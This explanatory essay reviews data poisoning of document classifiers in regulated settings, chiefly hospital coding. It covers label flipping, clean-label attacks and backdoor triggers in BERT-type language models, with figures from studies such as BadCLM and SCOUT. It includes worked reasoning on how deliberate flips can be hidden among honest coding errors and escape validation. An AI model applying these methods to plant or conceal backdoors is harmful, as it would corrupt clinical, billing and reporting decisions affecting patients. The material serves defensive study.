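# Data Poisoning of Document Classifiers in Regulated Environments

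## How document classifiers learn and what it means to poison them

A document classifier is a model that assigns a document one or more categories from a fixed list. Hospitals use such models to suggest billing codes for discharge summaries and to mark reports as urgent, and email services have long used them to filter spam. Most learn from documents that people have already sorted. A training program adjusts the model until its output matches those people's categories as often as possible. Data poisoning means deliberately altering data that a model learns from or relies on to change the model's behaviour. The attacker does not need to break into the running classifier, because its owner introduces the change by training on the altered data.

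Regulated environments are settings such as hospitals, drug companies and banks, where the category assigned to a document can affect a payment, a mandatory report or a decision about someone's care. Most evidence on poisoning comes from laboratory experiments, many of them on film reviews, email and other general text, so it matters which data a result came from.

### One discharge summary, from ward to retraining

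Before a patient goes home after four days in hospital with pneumonia, a doctor writes a discharge summary that records her test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that clinicians gather this material by hand from an electronic record that is about 80% free text. The paper describes a trial of GPT-4 for drafting these summaries, using records from a London hospital group, so a language model may write part of the summary.

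Software then copies the relevant fields out of the record, discards their formatting and joins them into the single string of text that the classifier receives. *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* describes a coding model that used 136,841 summaries from one Taiwanese hospital. A sample summary in the paper opens with the chief complaint ("Abdominal pain for 1 day") and the impression on admission.

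Each document then needs a label, the category that somebody records for it. A clinical coder reads the pneumonia summary and enters J18.9, the code for pneumonia of unspecified organism in the international classification of diseases (ICD-10). *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* defines clinical coding as extracting key information from clinical free text and representing it in standardised terminologies. Labelling is slow. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports that clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital needed an estimated 8 minutes 35 seconds to grade each of 1,876 discharge summaries for quality, a different labelling task that takes comparable effort. That is about 268 hours of clinician time, and another 107,000 summaries from the same period had no grades. Because labelling takes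 so long, developers may prefer to train on existing labels rather than have the documents read again. This makes provenance important, meaning a verifiable record of where data came from, who changed it and when.

The hospital now splits its labelled summaries into a training set and a test set. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* (Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues, 2025) describes an 80/20 split, which the Public Health Agency of Canada used when it trained a model to code injury reports from emergency departments. If the pneumonia summary lands in the training set, the hospital uses it for fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained language model on data for a particular task. The model outputs a score for every code on the list. The training program compares these scores with the recorded label to compute a loss, a number that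 is large when the labelled code has a low score. It then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set, usually several times.

This procedure does not check the label against the patient. If the label is wrong, the model learns the wrong answer, and if an irrelevant phrase repeatedly appears with the label J18.9, the model learns to treat it as evidence for that code. Most training-data poisoning exploits one of these two facts.

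In validation, the hospital runs the finished model on the test set and counts how often its output matches the recorded labels. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly. This count measures clean accuracy only if the test set is unaltered, and an attacker who changed the labelled data before the split has changed the test set too. With an 80/20 split, about 20 of every 100 falsified labels end up in the test set, where reproducing them counts as correct.

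A model that passes is deployed, usually with a person reviewing its output. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), whose model found most of the relevant codes but also proposed too many, argues that expert review remains essential. A coder accepts J18.9 or replaces it, and the correction can go back into the training data. Mukhi and colleagues describe such a loop, in which people review the cases where the model has low confidence and the model is then retrained. Our patient's summary may thus shape the model twice, once as an archived example and once as a correction.

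The same sequence occurs in other regulated settings: people write text, other people label it, and a model learns from the pairs. Drug companies sort adverse-event reports by seriousness, and the serious ones have shorter deadlines. Sponsors of clinical trials file protocols, consent forms and correspondence under prescribed headings so that inspectors can find them. Banks sort complaints by product and alleged fault.

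### Poisoning, honest error and evasion

Labels are often wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Mukhi and colleagues found that some coders had recorded injuries at the entrance of a building as indoors and others as outdoors. Coding doctors' visits for billing is even harder. *Taming the Real-world Complexities*, a report on a system in production use, found that internal and external experts disagreed on 56% of visits.

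*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this divergence as label noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) gives a range of 50% to 98% for the accuracy of manual coding in the UK, citing Burns and colleagues (2012).

Intent separates poisoning from such errors, but it cannot be detected from a single record. A J18.9 that a tired coder entered by mistake is identical to one that a saboteur entered on purpose. The pattern across many records can differ, because an attacker, unlike a tired coder, chooses which documents to alter. But honest errors also have patterns, as the building entrances show, and a small number of deliberate changes is easy to hide in a dataset on which experts often disagree.

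Evasion means altering one input so that an unchanged model misclassifies it, as when a spammer pads an advertisement with ordinary words to get it past a filter. Poisoning changes the model, or the data it relies on, and can affect how the model classifies documents the attacker has never seen.

### Three aims, and the numbers that show them

An attacker may want to make the classifier worse in general, make it fail on one class of document, or give it a backdoor. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style. The category that the attacker wants the model to output is called the target class. The three aims differ greatly in how visible they are.

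General degradation is the easiest to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls it availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that routine performance monitoring usually detects it because performance drops sharply.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one class. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 notes are urgent and a poisoned model marks every note as routine. The model is 95% accurate because it labels the 950 routine notes correctly, but it misses every urgent one. This failure shows up in recall, the share of documents truly in a class that the model assigns to it, which is 0% for urgent notes. A related measure, precision, is the share of documents the model assigns to a class that truly belong to it.

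Average scores also hide weak spots in models that no one has attacked. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (Malycha, White and colleagues, 2026) describes CODEXA, a hospital coding model trained on 500,000 episodes of care and tested on 50,000 more. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71%, but on complex acute episodes F1 fell to 57.86% and recall to 55.53%. CODEXA is still in validation, and all but one of the report's authors hold equity in the company that helped develop it, though these figures do little to promote the product.

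Recall cannot reveal a backdoor if no note in the test set contains the trigger, because the poisoned model can match a clean one on every metric the hospital computes. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, therefore holds that accuracy on held-out data alone cannot reveal a backdoor. Researchers instead measure the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Jin, Wang and Shang (2022), in *WeDef*, count only documents from other classes, since assigning a document to its correct class is not evidence of an attack. They also point out that a clean model scores above zero because it makes ordinary mistakes. For a two-class classifier, they put this baseline at one minus the accuracy, assuming that the trigger is unrelated to the task and that errors fall evenly on both classes.

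The catch for a defender is that computing the attack success rate requires the trigger. The experimenter knows it. The hospital does not.

Two further figures, the poison count and the poison rate, describe the attacker's effort. The poison count is the number of poisoned training documents, and the poison rate is that number as a share of the training set. For example, a training set of 10,000 documents, 100 of them poisoned, has a poison rate of 1%.

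### Four levels of access

An attacker's options depend on which part of the sequence they can reach. NIST lists six capabilities, including control of training data, the model and source code. For document classifiers, it is more practical to ask whether an attacker can change only the labels, the documents, the whole training process, or the data used after deployment.

Clinical coders, annotation contractors and anyone else with write access to the code field can poison a classifier by label flipping, which means changing the category recorded for a training document without changing its text. Flips can be random or targeted. For example, someone who relabels only the summaries that mention a certain drug can train the classifier to associate that drug with the wrong code.

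Doctors, other staff who write notes, and outsiders whose text enters the record can change documents. In the Canadian injury system, patients or their caregivers fill in the first part of the form, so members of the public routinely supply training text. Such people rarely control the label, and without that control they are limited to clean-label attacks, in which every altered training document still has a correct label. NIST considers clean-label attacks the more realistic assumption where labelling happens elsewhere, and notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. An insider who can change both text and label can attack more easily.

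The engineers who run the training process control all of it, as does a contractor who trains the model for the hospital. The supplier of the language model from which fine-tuning starts has partial control. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve the term "model poisoning" for attacks that alter the training procedure, and complain that other researchers use "poisoning" for both these and attacks on training data. The distinction matters because inspecting the hospital's own documents cannot reveal a backdoor that arrived inside a model file. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) describes such an attack in its threat model, where an attacker plants a tampered file in a compromised repository without ever touching the hospital's systems.

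Reviewers whose corrections are used for retraining have access to data used after deployment. People who maintain a reference store also have this access. A reference store is a collection of documents or labelled examples that a language model looks up while classifying, and changes to it take effect without retraining.

Backdoors complicate this scheme because the trigger has to appear in a document after deployment as well as in training. NIST calls them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Fendley and colleagues allow for an exception, in which the attacker doesn't alter later documents but uses a feature already present in them as the trigger. That exception seems worth taking seriously for clinical text, which is full of stock phrases.

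### Origins in spam filters and film reviews

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described attacks on a document classifier, the popular spam filter SpamBayes. An organisation might retrain SpamBayes every week on the mail it received, so anyone who could send it email could contribute training data.

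SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam) and combines the scores of the most indicative words in a message. A word's raw score is the share of spam messages containing it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages containing it. If the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones, its raw score is 1/21, or about 0.05. If an attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam, the word appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its raw score rises to about 0.83.

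The attackers did this to tens of thousands of words at once by filling each message with a whole dictionary. When they controlled 1% of the training messages, the version of the attack that used the most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, in tests on a public corpus that included Enron emails. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attack required, because the messages were so long that at 2% of messages they held over six times as many words as all the original mail. Every attack message was spam and carried the label "spam", so this would now be called a clean-label attack.

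A second version of the attack targeted a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attackers guessed 30% of the target's words, they changed its classification in 60% of cases, though the test used only 20 target messages. Nelson and colleagues left open how well the defence would work against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to avoid it. They expected that such an attacker could adjust the messages to escape checks on size or vocabulary.

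Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image recognition in 2017, and the technique later spread to text. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) tried one on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes text word by word and keeps a running memory. The network sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Dai and Chen took negative reviews from a training set of 10,000, inserted a harmless sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" at a random position in each, and changed the label to positive.

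With 100 poisoned reviews and a fifteen-word trigger, the attack success rate was 95.47%. A five-word trigger reached 81.96%. The clean model's accuracy was 84.50%, so by the reasoning of Jin and colleagues, the success rate would be about 15% even without a trigger, and most of the measured success is due to the trigger. After the fifteen-word attack, accuracy on clean reviews was 84.37%, a drop too small for routine validation to detect.

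Dai and Chen named outsourced training and malicious insiders as the likely routes for poisoning. Their experiment used two classes, one kind of text and a model far simpler than those now in use. The random placement also put some trigger sentences in the middle of other sentences, where a person reading the training reviews would probably have noticed them.

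## Changing labels to make a classifier worse

Label flipping changes only a document's label, whereas Dai and Chen also altered the text of every poisoned review. With two categories, a flip swaps one label for the other. With more than two, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines a flip as replacing the label with one chosen at random from the remaining categories. It also notes that an attacker can do more damage by choosing which documents to flip. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the technique to 2010 work on spam filters, in which Barreno and colleagues labeled legitimate emails as spam.

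The number of flips is a poor guide to the harm they do. It matters more whether they all go in the same direction.

### Random flips and one-sided flips

Suppose a hospital sorts notes into urgent and routine. Let h(x) be the true probability that a note with text x is urgent. This probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because patients in different conditions can have similar notes. A classifier with access to h(x) would make the fewest mistakes by labeling a note urgent whenever h(x) exceeds 0.5.

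Suppose an attacker flips labels at random, in both directions, at a rate r. A note is labeled "urgent" if it is urgent and kept its label, which has probability (1 − r)h(x), or if it is routine and the attacker flipped its label, which has probability r(1 − h(x)). The classifier learns the sum of these, (1 − 2r)h(x) + r. If h(x) is 0.5, the learned probability is also 0.5 for any r, and as long as r is below 0.5, every other note stays on the same side of that boundary. For example, at r = 0.3 a note with h(x) = 0.9 gets a learned probability of 0.66, so the classifier is less confident but gives the same answer. At r = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the classifier learns to give the opposite answers.

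One-sided flipping, by contrast, moves the boundary. If the attacker relabels a share r of the urgent notes as routine and leaves the routine notes alone, the learned probability is (1 − r)h(x), which exceeds 0.5 only when h(x) is above 0.5/(1 − r).

If 500 of 10,000 notes are urgent and the attacker relabels 150 of those as routine, 1.5% of all labels change, but r is 150/500, or 0.3, and the effective threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A note with a 65% chance of being urgent, which a clean model would flag, now gets a learned probability of about 0.46 and is classified as routine. If the attacker relabels 250 urgent notes, or 2.5% of all labels, the threshold reaches 1 and the ideal classifier never labels a note urgent. If the attacker instead flipped 150 labels at random across all 10,000 notes, the poison rate would still be 1.5%, but only seven or eight of the flips would fall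 on urgent notes and the boundary would stay at 0.5.

An attacker can go further by concentrating the flips in one group of notes. Suppose 40 of the 500 urgent notes mention a particular drug, and the attacker relabels 24 of them as routine. Within that group r is 0.6, so a classifier that can recognise the group by the drug's name will classify every note in it as routine. The attack changes 0.24% of all the labels.

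### What limited data changes

The derivation assumes unlimited training data and a well-calibrated model, meaning that 70% of the notes it scores at 0.7 carry the label "urgent". It also assumes that, within a class or group, the chance of a flip does not depend on the text. Real training sets are finite, which makes random flips more harmful than the formula suggests. Random flipping narrows the gap in the probability of an "urgent" label between a certainly urgent note and a certainly routine one from 1 to 1 − 2r, which is 0.2 when r is 0.4. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of notes, so detecting a gap one fifth as wide takes roughly 25 times as many notes. Large models can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

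Two recent experiments measured how much accuracy text classifiers lose when training labels are flipped. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels in both directions in a set of positive and negative Yelp reviews and fine-tuned three language models on them. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on IMDB film reviews, used it to identify the most influential reviews, and flipped the labels of those. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews.

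| Model | Reviews | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Yelp | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | Yelp | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Yelp | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB, influential reviews flipped | 91.1% | not tested | 83.6% | 77.2% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, presumably by chance, so differences of a few points between the Yelp figures mean little. Losses are mostly small when 20% of labels are flipped and large at 40%, which is still below the theoretical limit of 50%. Choosing influential reviews did not help the attacker much at low rates, since flipping 10% of them lowered RoBERTa's score by less than one point. With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa peaked at 86.8% during training and then declined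 to 83.6%, which is a sign of memorisation.

Small datasets are more vulnerable to corrupted labels. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) describes tests on product data from the online shop Flipkart, with many classes and only a few dozen training examples in each. The tests measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare and common classes count equally. The language model ModernBERT scored 68.4% with 10% of labels corrupted and 60.0% with 20% corrupted. It scored 69.8% when the training data was cut in half, so for this model, corrupting 10% of labels did slightly more harm than removing half the examples.

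An attacker who only wants to lower overall accuracy must therefore flip many labels, at least on two-class review data. Errors that depend on the text may do more damage than these figures suggest. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2022) that the language model BERT is robust to artificial label errors but degrades substantially under realistic ones, which cluster on particular kinds of document.

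### Which documents bear the loss

The accuracy figures above average over both classes, so they cannot show whether an attack harmed one class more than the other. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) points out that if an attack ruins accuracy on only one class, overall accuracy falls by at most that class's share of the data. A model that marks every note as routine is therefore still 95% accurate if 95% of the notes are routine.

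That paper's experiment used sound recordings of vehicles. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training labels, caused the model to classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. This effect is stronger than it should be. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so 48 flips affected roughly one truck in six, and the formula gives a threshold of only 0.6. Four times as many flips had no greater effect. Misclassifying nearly all the trucks should also have lowered accuracy by almost three points, unless the clean model already misclassified most of them. The paper attributes the missing drop to variation between training runs. The ceiling on accuracy loss is sound, but the finding that 48 flips suffice needs replication, preferably on text.

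*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports more consistent figures for image classifiers that several parties trained jointly without pooling their data. Relabeling examples of one class as another usually lowered recall on the first class by more than 6%. The effect on the remaining classes was about ten times smaller.

The closest clinical experiment used blood tests and vital signs rather than documents. Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Label Noise for Electronic Health Records*, trained a neural network to detect COVID-19 in patients arriving at emergency departments. The training set had 22,737 visits, of which 1,182 were positive. They relabelled between 10% and 40% of the positive visits as negative, and 0.5% of the negative visits as positive. Even at the 40% level, they changed only about 580 labels, or 2.6% of the total.

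They then adjusted the decision threshold so that the model would catch about 85% of infected patients. In theory this should undo the damage, because one-sided flipping lowers every score in proportion and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. It worked up to a flip rate of 20%. On test patients from the same hospital trust, the model correctly cleared 72.2% of uninfected patients with no added errors and 72.3% with 20% of the positive labels flipped. This fell to 59.3% at a flip rate of 30% and 54.8% at 40%. In a test set with 7,195 uninfected patients, the 40% flip rate produces about 3,250 false alarms instead of 2,000. A small part of the increase comes from the threshold, since the model also caught slightly more infected patients (87.0%, up from 84.1%). The rest is probably because too few correctly labeled positives remained for the network to learn the ranking well.

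Medical image classifiers show a similar tolerance for moderate label error. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, classifiers of tissue slides could compensate for about 10% wrong labels with two classes and 20% with more.

Sometimes an attacker cares about only one document, such as their own insurance claim. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) estimated the minimum number of training labels an attacker must flip to change the classification of one chosen document. They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete and intractable for large datasets, so they computed an upper bound. Their method adds many copies of the target document with the desired label, trains a classifier, and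 counts the original training documents it misclassifies, whose labels are the ones to flip.

For 6,920 sentences from film reviews, represented by word counts, the average bound was 1,758 labels, or 25%. For student essays, represented by the output of BERT, it was 351 of 11,678, or 3%, but flipping those labels changed the target's classification only 22% of the time. On the film sentences, an older method that assumes full knowledge of the classifier needed 67 flips on average and worked 61% of the time. These figures vary too much to support a rule of thumb, but they suggest that knowing the model can save an attacker many flips, and that the number of flips needed to attack one document differs greatly between datasets.

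### Why validation can look normal

The experiments above measured accuracy against correct labels. A hospital may not have correct labels to test against, because if an attacker flipped labels before the data was split into training and test sets, the test set contains flipped labels too.

Suppose 100 test notes each have a 60% chance of being urgent, so about 60 are urgent and 40 are routine. After the attacker relabels 30% of the urgent ones, the records list 42 as urgent and 58 as routine. A clean model classifies all 100 as urgent and is right 60 times, but it scores only 42% against the records. The poisoned model classifies all 100 as routine and misses every urgent case, yet it scores 58%. Anyone comparing the two models by their scores on this test set would choose the poisoned one.

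The poisoned model finds none of the 42 notes still marked urgent, so recall on the urgent class falls even on the altered test set. A hospital that knew an earlier model's recall could notice the drop. But an attacker can avoid this drop by relabeling every urgent note that mentions a particular drug. The urgent class then contains no notes about that drug, so recall does not count the ones the model misses. The only trace in the totals is a slightly lower number of urgent notes than in previous years.

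### Errors that coders already make

Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. In *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2021), expert coders rechecked the diagnosis codes on 29,826 radiology notes from several clinical sites. At least two experts reviewed each note, and a more experienced third settled disagreements. The experts kept the original set of codes in 65.2% of notes. In 14.0% they replaced one code with another, and in the rest they added codes, removed them or made larger changes. The sample was stratified to cover different sets of codes, so 65.2% is not an estimate for all radiology notes. The experts could also see the original codes, which probably made them more likely to agree. Even so, two experts reviewing the same note chose identical codes only 72% of the time.

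Many of the errors went in one direction. The original coders often recorded a generic symptom, such as low back pain, when the note supported a specific diagnosis, such as spinal stenosis. Official guidance accepts symptom codes only where the provider has not confirmed a related diagnosis. These errors follow the same pattern as one-sided flipping but are unintentional. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, which concerns physiological signals, also distinguishes random errors, which can come from fatigue, from class-dependent errors, which can come from unconscious bias or a misunderstood protocol.

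Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 174,532 notes with the original codes. They measured average precision, which is high when the notes that truly have a code come at the top of the classifier's ranking. The mean score was 88.5% against the original codes but 48.1% against the experts' codes. The experts had assigned the code for low back pain to only three of the ten notes that the classifier ranked highest for it. The other seven had more specific diagnoses.

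The paper says the two averages cover the 100 most common codes, but it repeats the same numbers in its results for 16 codes with known labelling problems. The averages more likely cover only those 16. Only 32 of the 100 codes changed by more than 20 points, and even if all 32 had dropped from 100% to zero, they would have lowered the overall average by 32 points, not 40. The gap is therefore best read as showing how misleading validation can be for badly coded categories, not for coding in general.

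The direction of the gap can also indicate whether the errors are random or systematic. When errors are random, a classifier should score higher against corrected labels than against the faulty ones, because the errors average out in training. Kim and colleagues found the reverse and concluded that the errors were systematic. They then trained a model to separate each symptom code from the diagnoses that coders confuse with it. Its score against the experts' codes rose from 48.1% to 63.3%, but its score against the original codes fell from 88.5% to 73.5%, so a hospital with only the original codes would have thought the model had become much worse.

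The codes on discharge summaries may also have no basis in the text. Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan, in *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*, used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to review 10,000 notes from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records that many researchers use to test coding models. For every code on a note, the model checked whether the text supported it, quoted the evidence, and suggested a better code where it found one. In one example, a note mentions only a follow-up after an oncology consultation, but the record contains a code for lung cancer. A classifier trained on such pairs can learn to treat the phrase "oncology follow-up" as evidence of a specific cancer.

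The researchers then trained six coding models on the original codes and again on the supported codes alone. Removing unsupported codes raised F1 for every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested each model on the same version of the labels it was trained on. Unsupported codes are impossible to predict from the text, so removing them makes the test easier. An unsupported code may also be correct, because the diagnosis may appear elsewhere in the patient's record. The researchers have not yet checked a sample of DeepSeek's judgements by hand. DeepSeek's suggested replacements came only from the same category as the original code, whereas Kim and colleagues found that 41% of single-code replacements crossed into a different chapter of the classification.

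### How honest error hides deliberate flips

An attacker can imitate common labeling mistakes, for example by changing "spinal stenosis" to "low back pain", so that the changed labels follow the same pattern across the archive as honest errors.

Rechecking a sample of notes does not easily expose such an attack. Suppose a hospital has experts review 200 of its 10,000 notes, and they disagree with honest coders about 35% of the time, as in the radiology study. The hospital would expect around 70 disagreements, give or take about seven by chance. If an attacker had flipped 150 labels across the whole archive, the sample would contain only about three of them, well below the variation expected by chance.

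Honest errors make the attack easier because they count towards the same threshold. If coders have already marked 100 of the 500 urgent notes as routine by mistake, r is 0.2 before the attack. The attacker then has to relabel only 150 more to raise r to 0.5, at which point the ideal classifier classifies no notes as urgent. Without the coders' errors, the attacker would have to relabel 250. False corrections by reviewers after deployment can raise r further when the hospital retrains the model.

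Label-audit software can search a whole archive for suspicious labels instead of a sample, but it looks for wrong labels whatever their cause. The model can also learn the wrong labels before anyone checks them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes tests in which language models were trained on news articles. Human mistakes had made 37.8% of the labels wrong. Once a model had fitted the wrong labels, an error count based on that model gave only a lower bound on how many there were.

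## Hidden triggers that switch the predicted class

An attacker who relabels notes about one drug can affect only notes about that drug. A backdoor removes this limit, because the attacker can later add the trigger to any document whose category they want to change.

### How a model learns the shortcut

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 notes, 500 of them urgent. An attacker adds a nonsense word to 100 of the urgent notes and relabels those as routine. Early in training, the model scores these notes as urgent because they describe urgent cases, so the loss on them is large. The training program could reduce that loss by giving less weight to words such as "sepsis", but this would raise the loss on the 400 urgent notes with correct labels. Treating the nonsense word as strong evidence for "routine" reduces the loss just as well without raising it on other notes, because no other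 note contains the word. The model learns to link the word to "routine", the attacker's target class, and still classifies ordinary notes correctly.

Adding a hidden trigger is in effect one-sided label flipping within a group of notes that the attacker created. If p of the notes that read as urgent and contain the trigger are poisoned and m are honest, the probability that such a note is labeled urgent is m/(m + p). When the trigger is a nonsense word, m is 0, so a single poisoned note is enough to make this probability 0, although in practice a model needs repeated examples to learn the association.

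An ordinary word is harder to use as a trigger. If 120 clean urgent notes mention fever, the attacker needs more than 120 poisoned notes to push the probability of "urgent" below 0.5. The ideal classifier would then misclassify the clean fever notes too. Recall on urgent notes would fall by about a third, which a hospital could notice.

A rare trigger causes no such drop, because ordinary test notes do not contain it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities. The model ignores wrong suggestions from the user unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", when it agrees with them. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word phrases.

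Guessing part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that two words from a longer trigger phrase could do so. But attackers can prevent this through training. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that works only when several chosen words appear together, because the training data also includes correctly labelled texts that contain only some of those words.

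### Words, sentences, structure and style

*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against backdoors and also measures how several attacks affect undefended models. The researchers fine-tuned small language models with 5%, 8% and 10% of the training texts poisoned and averaged the results. The first four rows of the table cover two models and three datasets (film sentences, longer film reviews and news articles). The last two rows cover three models on one dataset each.

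| Trigger | Texts | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter strings such as "cf" | Film reviews, news | 90–95% | 91–100% |
| An added sentence | Film reviews, news | 89–96% | 89–100% |
| A fixed sentence structure | Film reviews, news | 63–79% | 55–99% |
| Biblical style | Film reviews, news | 90–94% | 96–99% |
| The name of an invented app | Mental-health texts | 90–92% | 95–100% |
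| The word "fever" | Symptom descriptions | 79–88% | 69–96% |

Rare strings work well as triggers because almost nothing else in the data contains them, but this also makes them look odd. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) concludes that people can easily spot the poisoned samples that most attack methods produce. Clinical notes might hide such strings better because they are full of abbreviations, but a string that is rare in film reviews may be common in clinical notes. "CF" is a standard abbreviation for cystic fibrosis, and "mb", which researchers have used as a trigger, appears in the name of a heart test, CK-MB.

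An added sentence can be grammatical and still out of place. Afane and colleagues used a version of Dai and Chen's sentence about a 3D movie, which would fit in a film review but not in a news article.

Syntax and style triggers change how a text is written, without inserting anything into it. For a syntax trigger, the attacker rewrites each poisoned text to fit one grammatical template. For a style trigger, a paraphrasing program rewrites each text in a style such as Biblical English. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes both as stealthier than simple word triggers and says style triggers preserve the meaning of the sentence.

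Syntax triggers have preserved meaning less well. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) compared poisoned texts with their originals using a similarity score that approaches 1 when two texts mean the same thing. Syntactic rewriting scored 0.65 to 0.72, while the paper's own method, which generates a different trigger for each text, scored 0.79 to 0.87.

The syntax attack was also noticeable in the SCOUT experiments. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, scored 79% on film sentences after the attack, while an unpoisoned DistilBERT scored 89% on the same dataset in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025). An owner who expected 89% would probably investigate. Such a large loss isn't inevitable. Kirci and Gursoy's own syntax attack lowered the model's score by about one point, with only 2% of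 the training texts poisoned and all labels correct.

These success rates may also overstate the backdoor's effect, because an unpoisoned model may also call a negative review positive if rewriting garbles it. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that such errors, not the backdoor, were the main cause of the high success rates of style and syntax attacks. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate on the same rewritten texts from the poisoned model's. Afane and colleagues do not report the clean model's rate, so the 96% to 99% for Biblical style is an upper limit on what the backdoor contributed.

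A trigger does not have to be one feature in one place. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread over a conversation, and other work in which fine-tuning the model activated the backdoor.

### BadCLM, a backdoor in models that read hospital notes

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in models that use clinical notes from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They treated each visit as a separate case and used 14,068 visits for training, 3,086 for validation and 3,107 for testing. Patients died in 13% of the training visits.

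The researchers attacked four BERT-type models. The original BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and the other three were trained on biomedical papers or clinical notes. Because deaths are rare, the researchers measured normal performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

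| Model | Attack success rate | AUC of backdoored model, no trigger | AUC of clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 91% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| BioRoBERTa | 91% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BioBERT | 90% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| BERT | 88% | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The backdoor lowered AUC by 0.01 at most, so a hospital that checked AUC on ordinary notes would find nothing wrong.

The BadCLM attack depends on control of training. BERT-type models contain attention heads, components that set how strongly the representation of each word draws on the others. Lyu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes some of these heads to concentrate on the trigger. A hospital that trains its own model would not include this term, even if someone had tampered with its notes. BadCLM therefore shows what an untrusted contractor could build or a downloaded classifier could contain, but it does not show that altered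 notes alone would have the same effect.

The researchers argue that ordinary training is not enough for an effective attack on clinical text, but they report no run without the extra term, so this remains untested. Lyu made that comparison for general text in his dissertation, using BERT for sentiment analysis. The extra term raised the attack success rate at almost every poison rate he tried.

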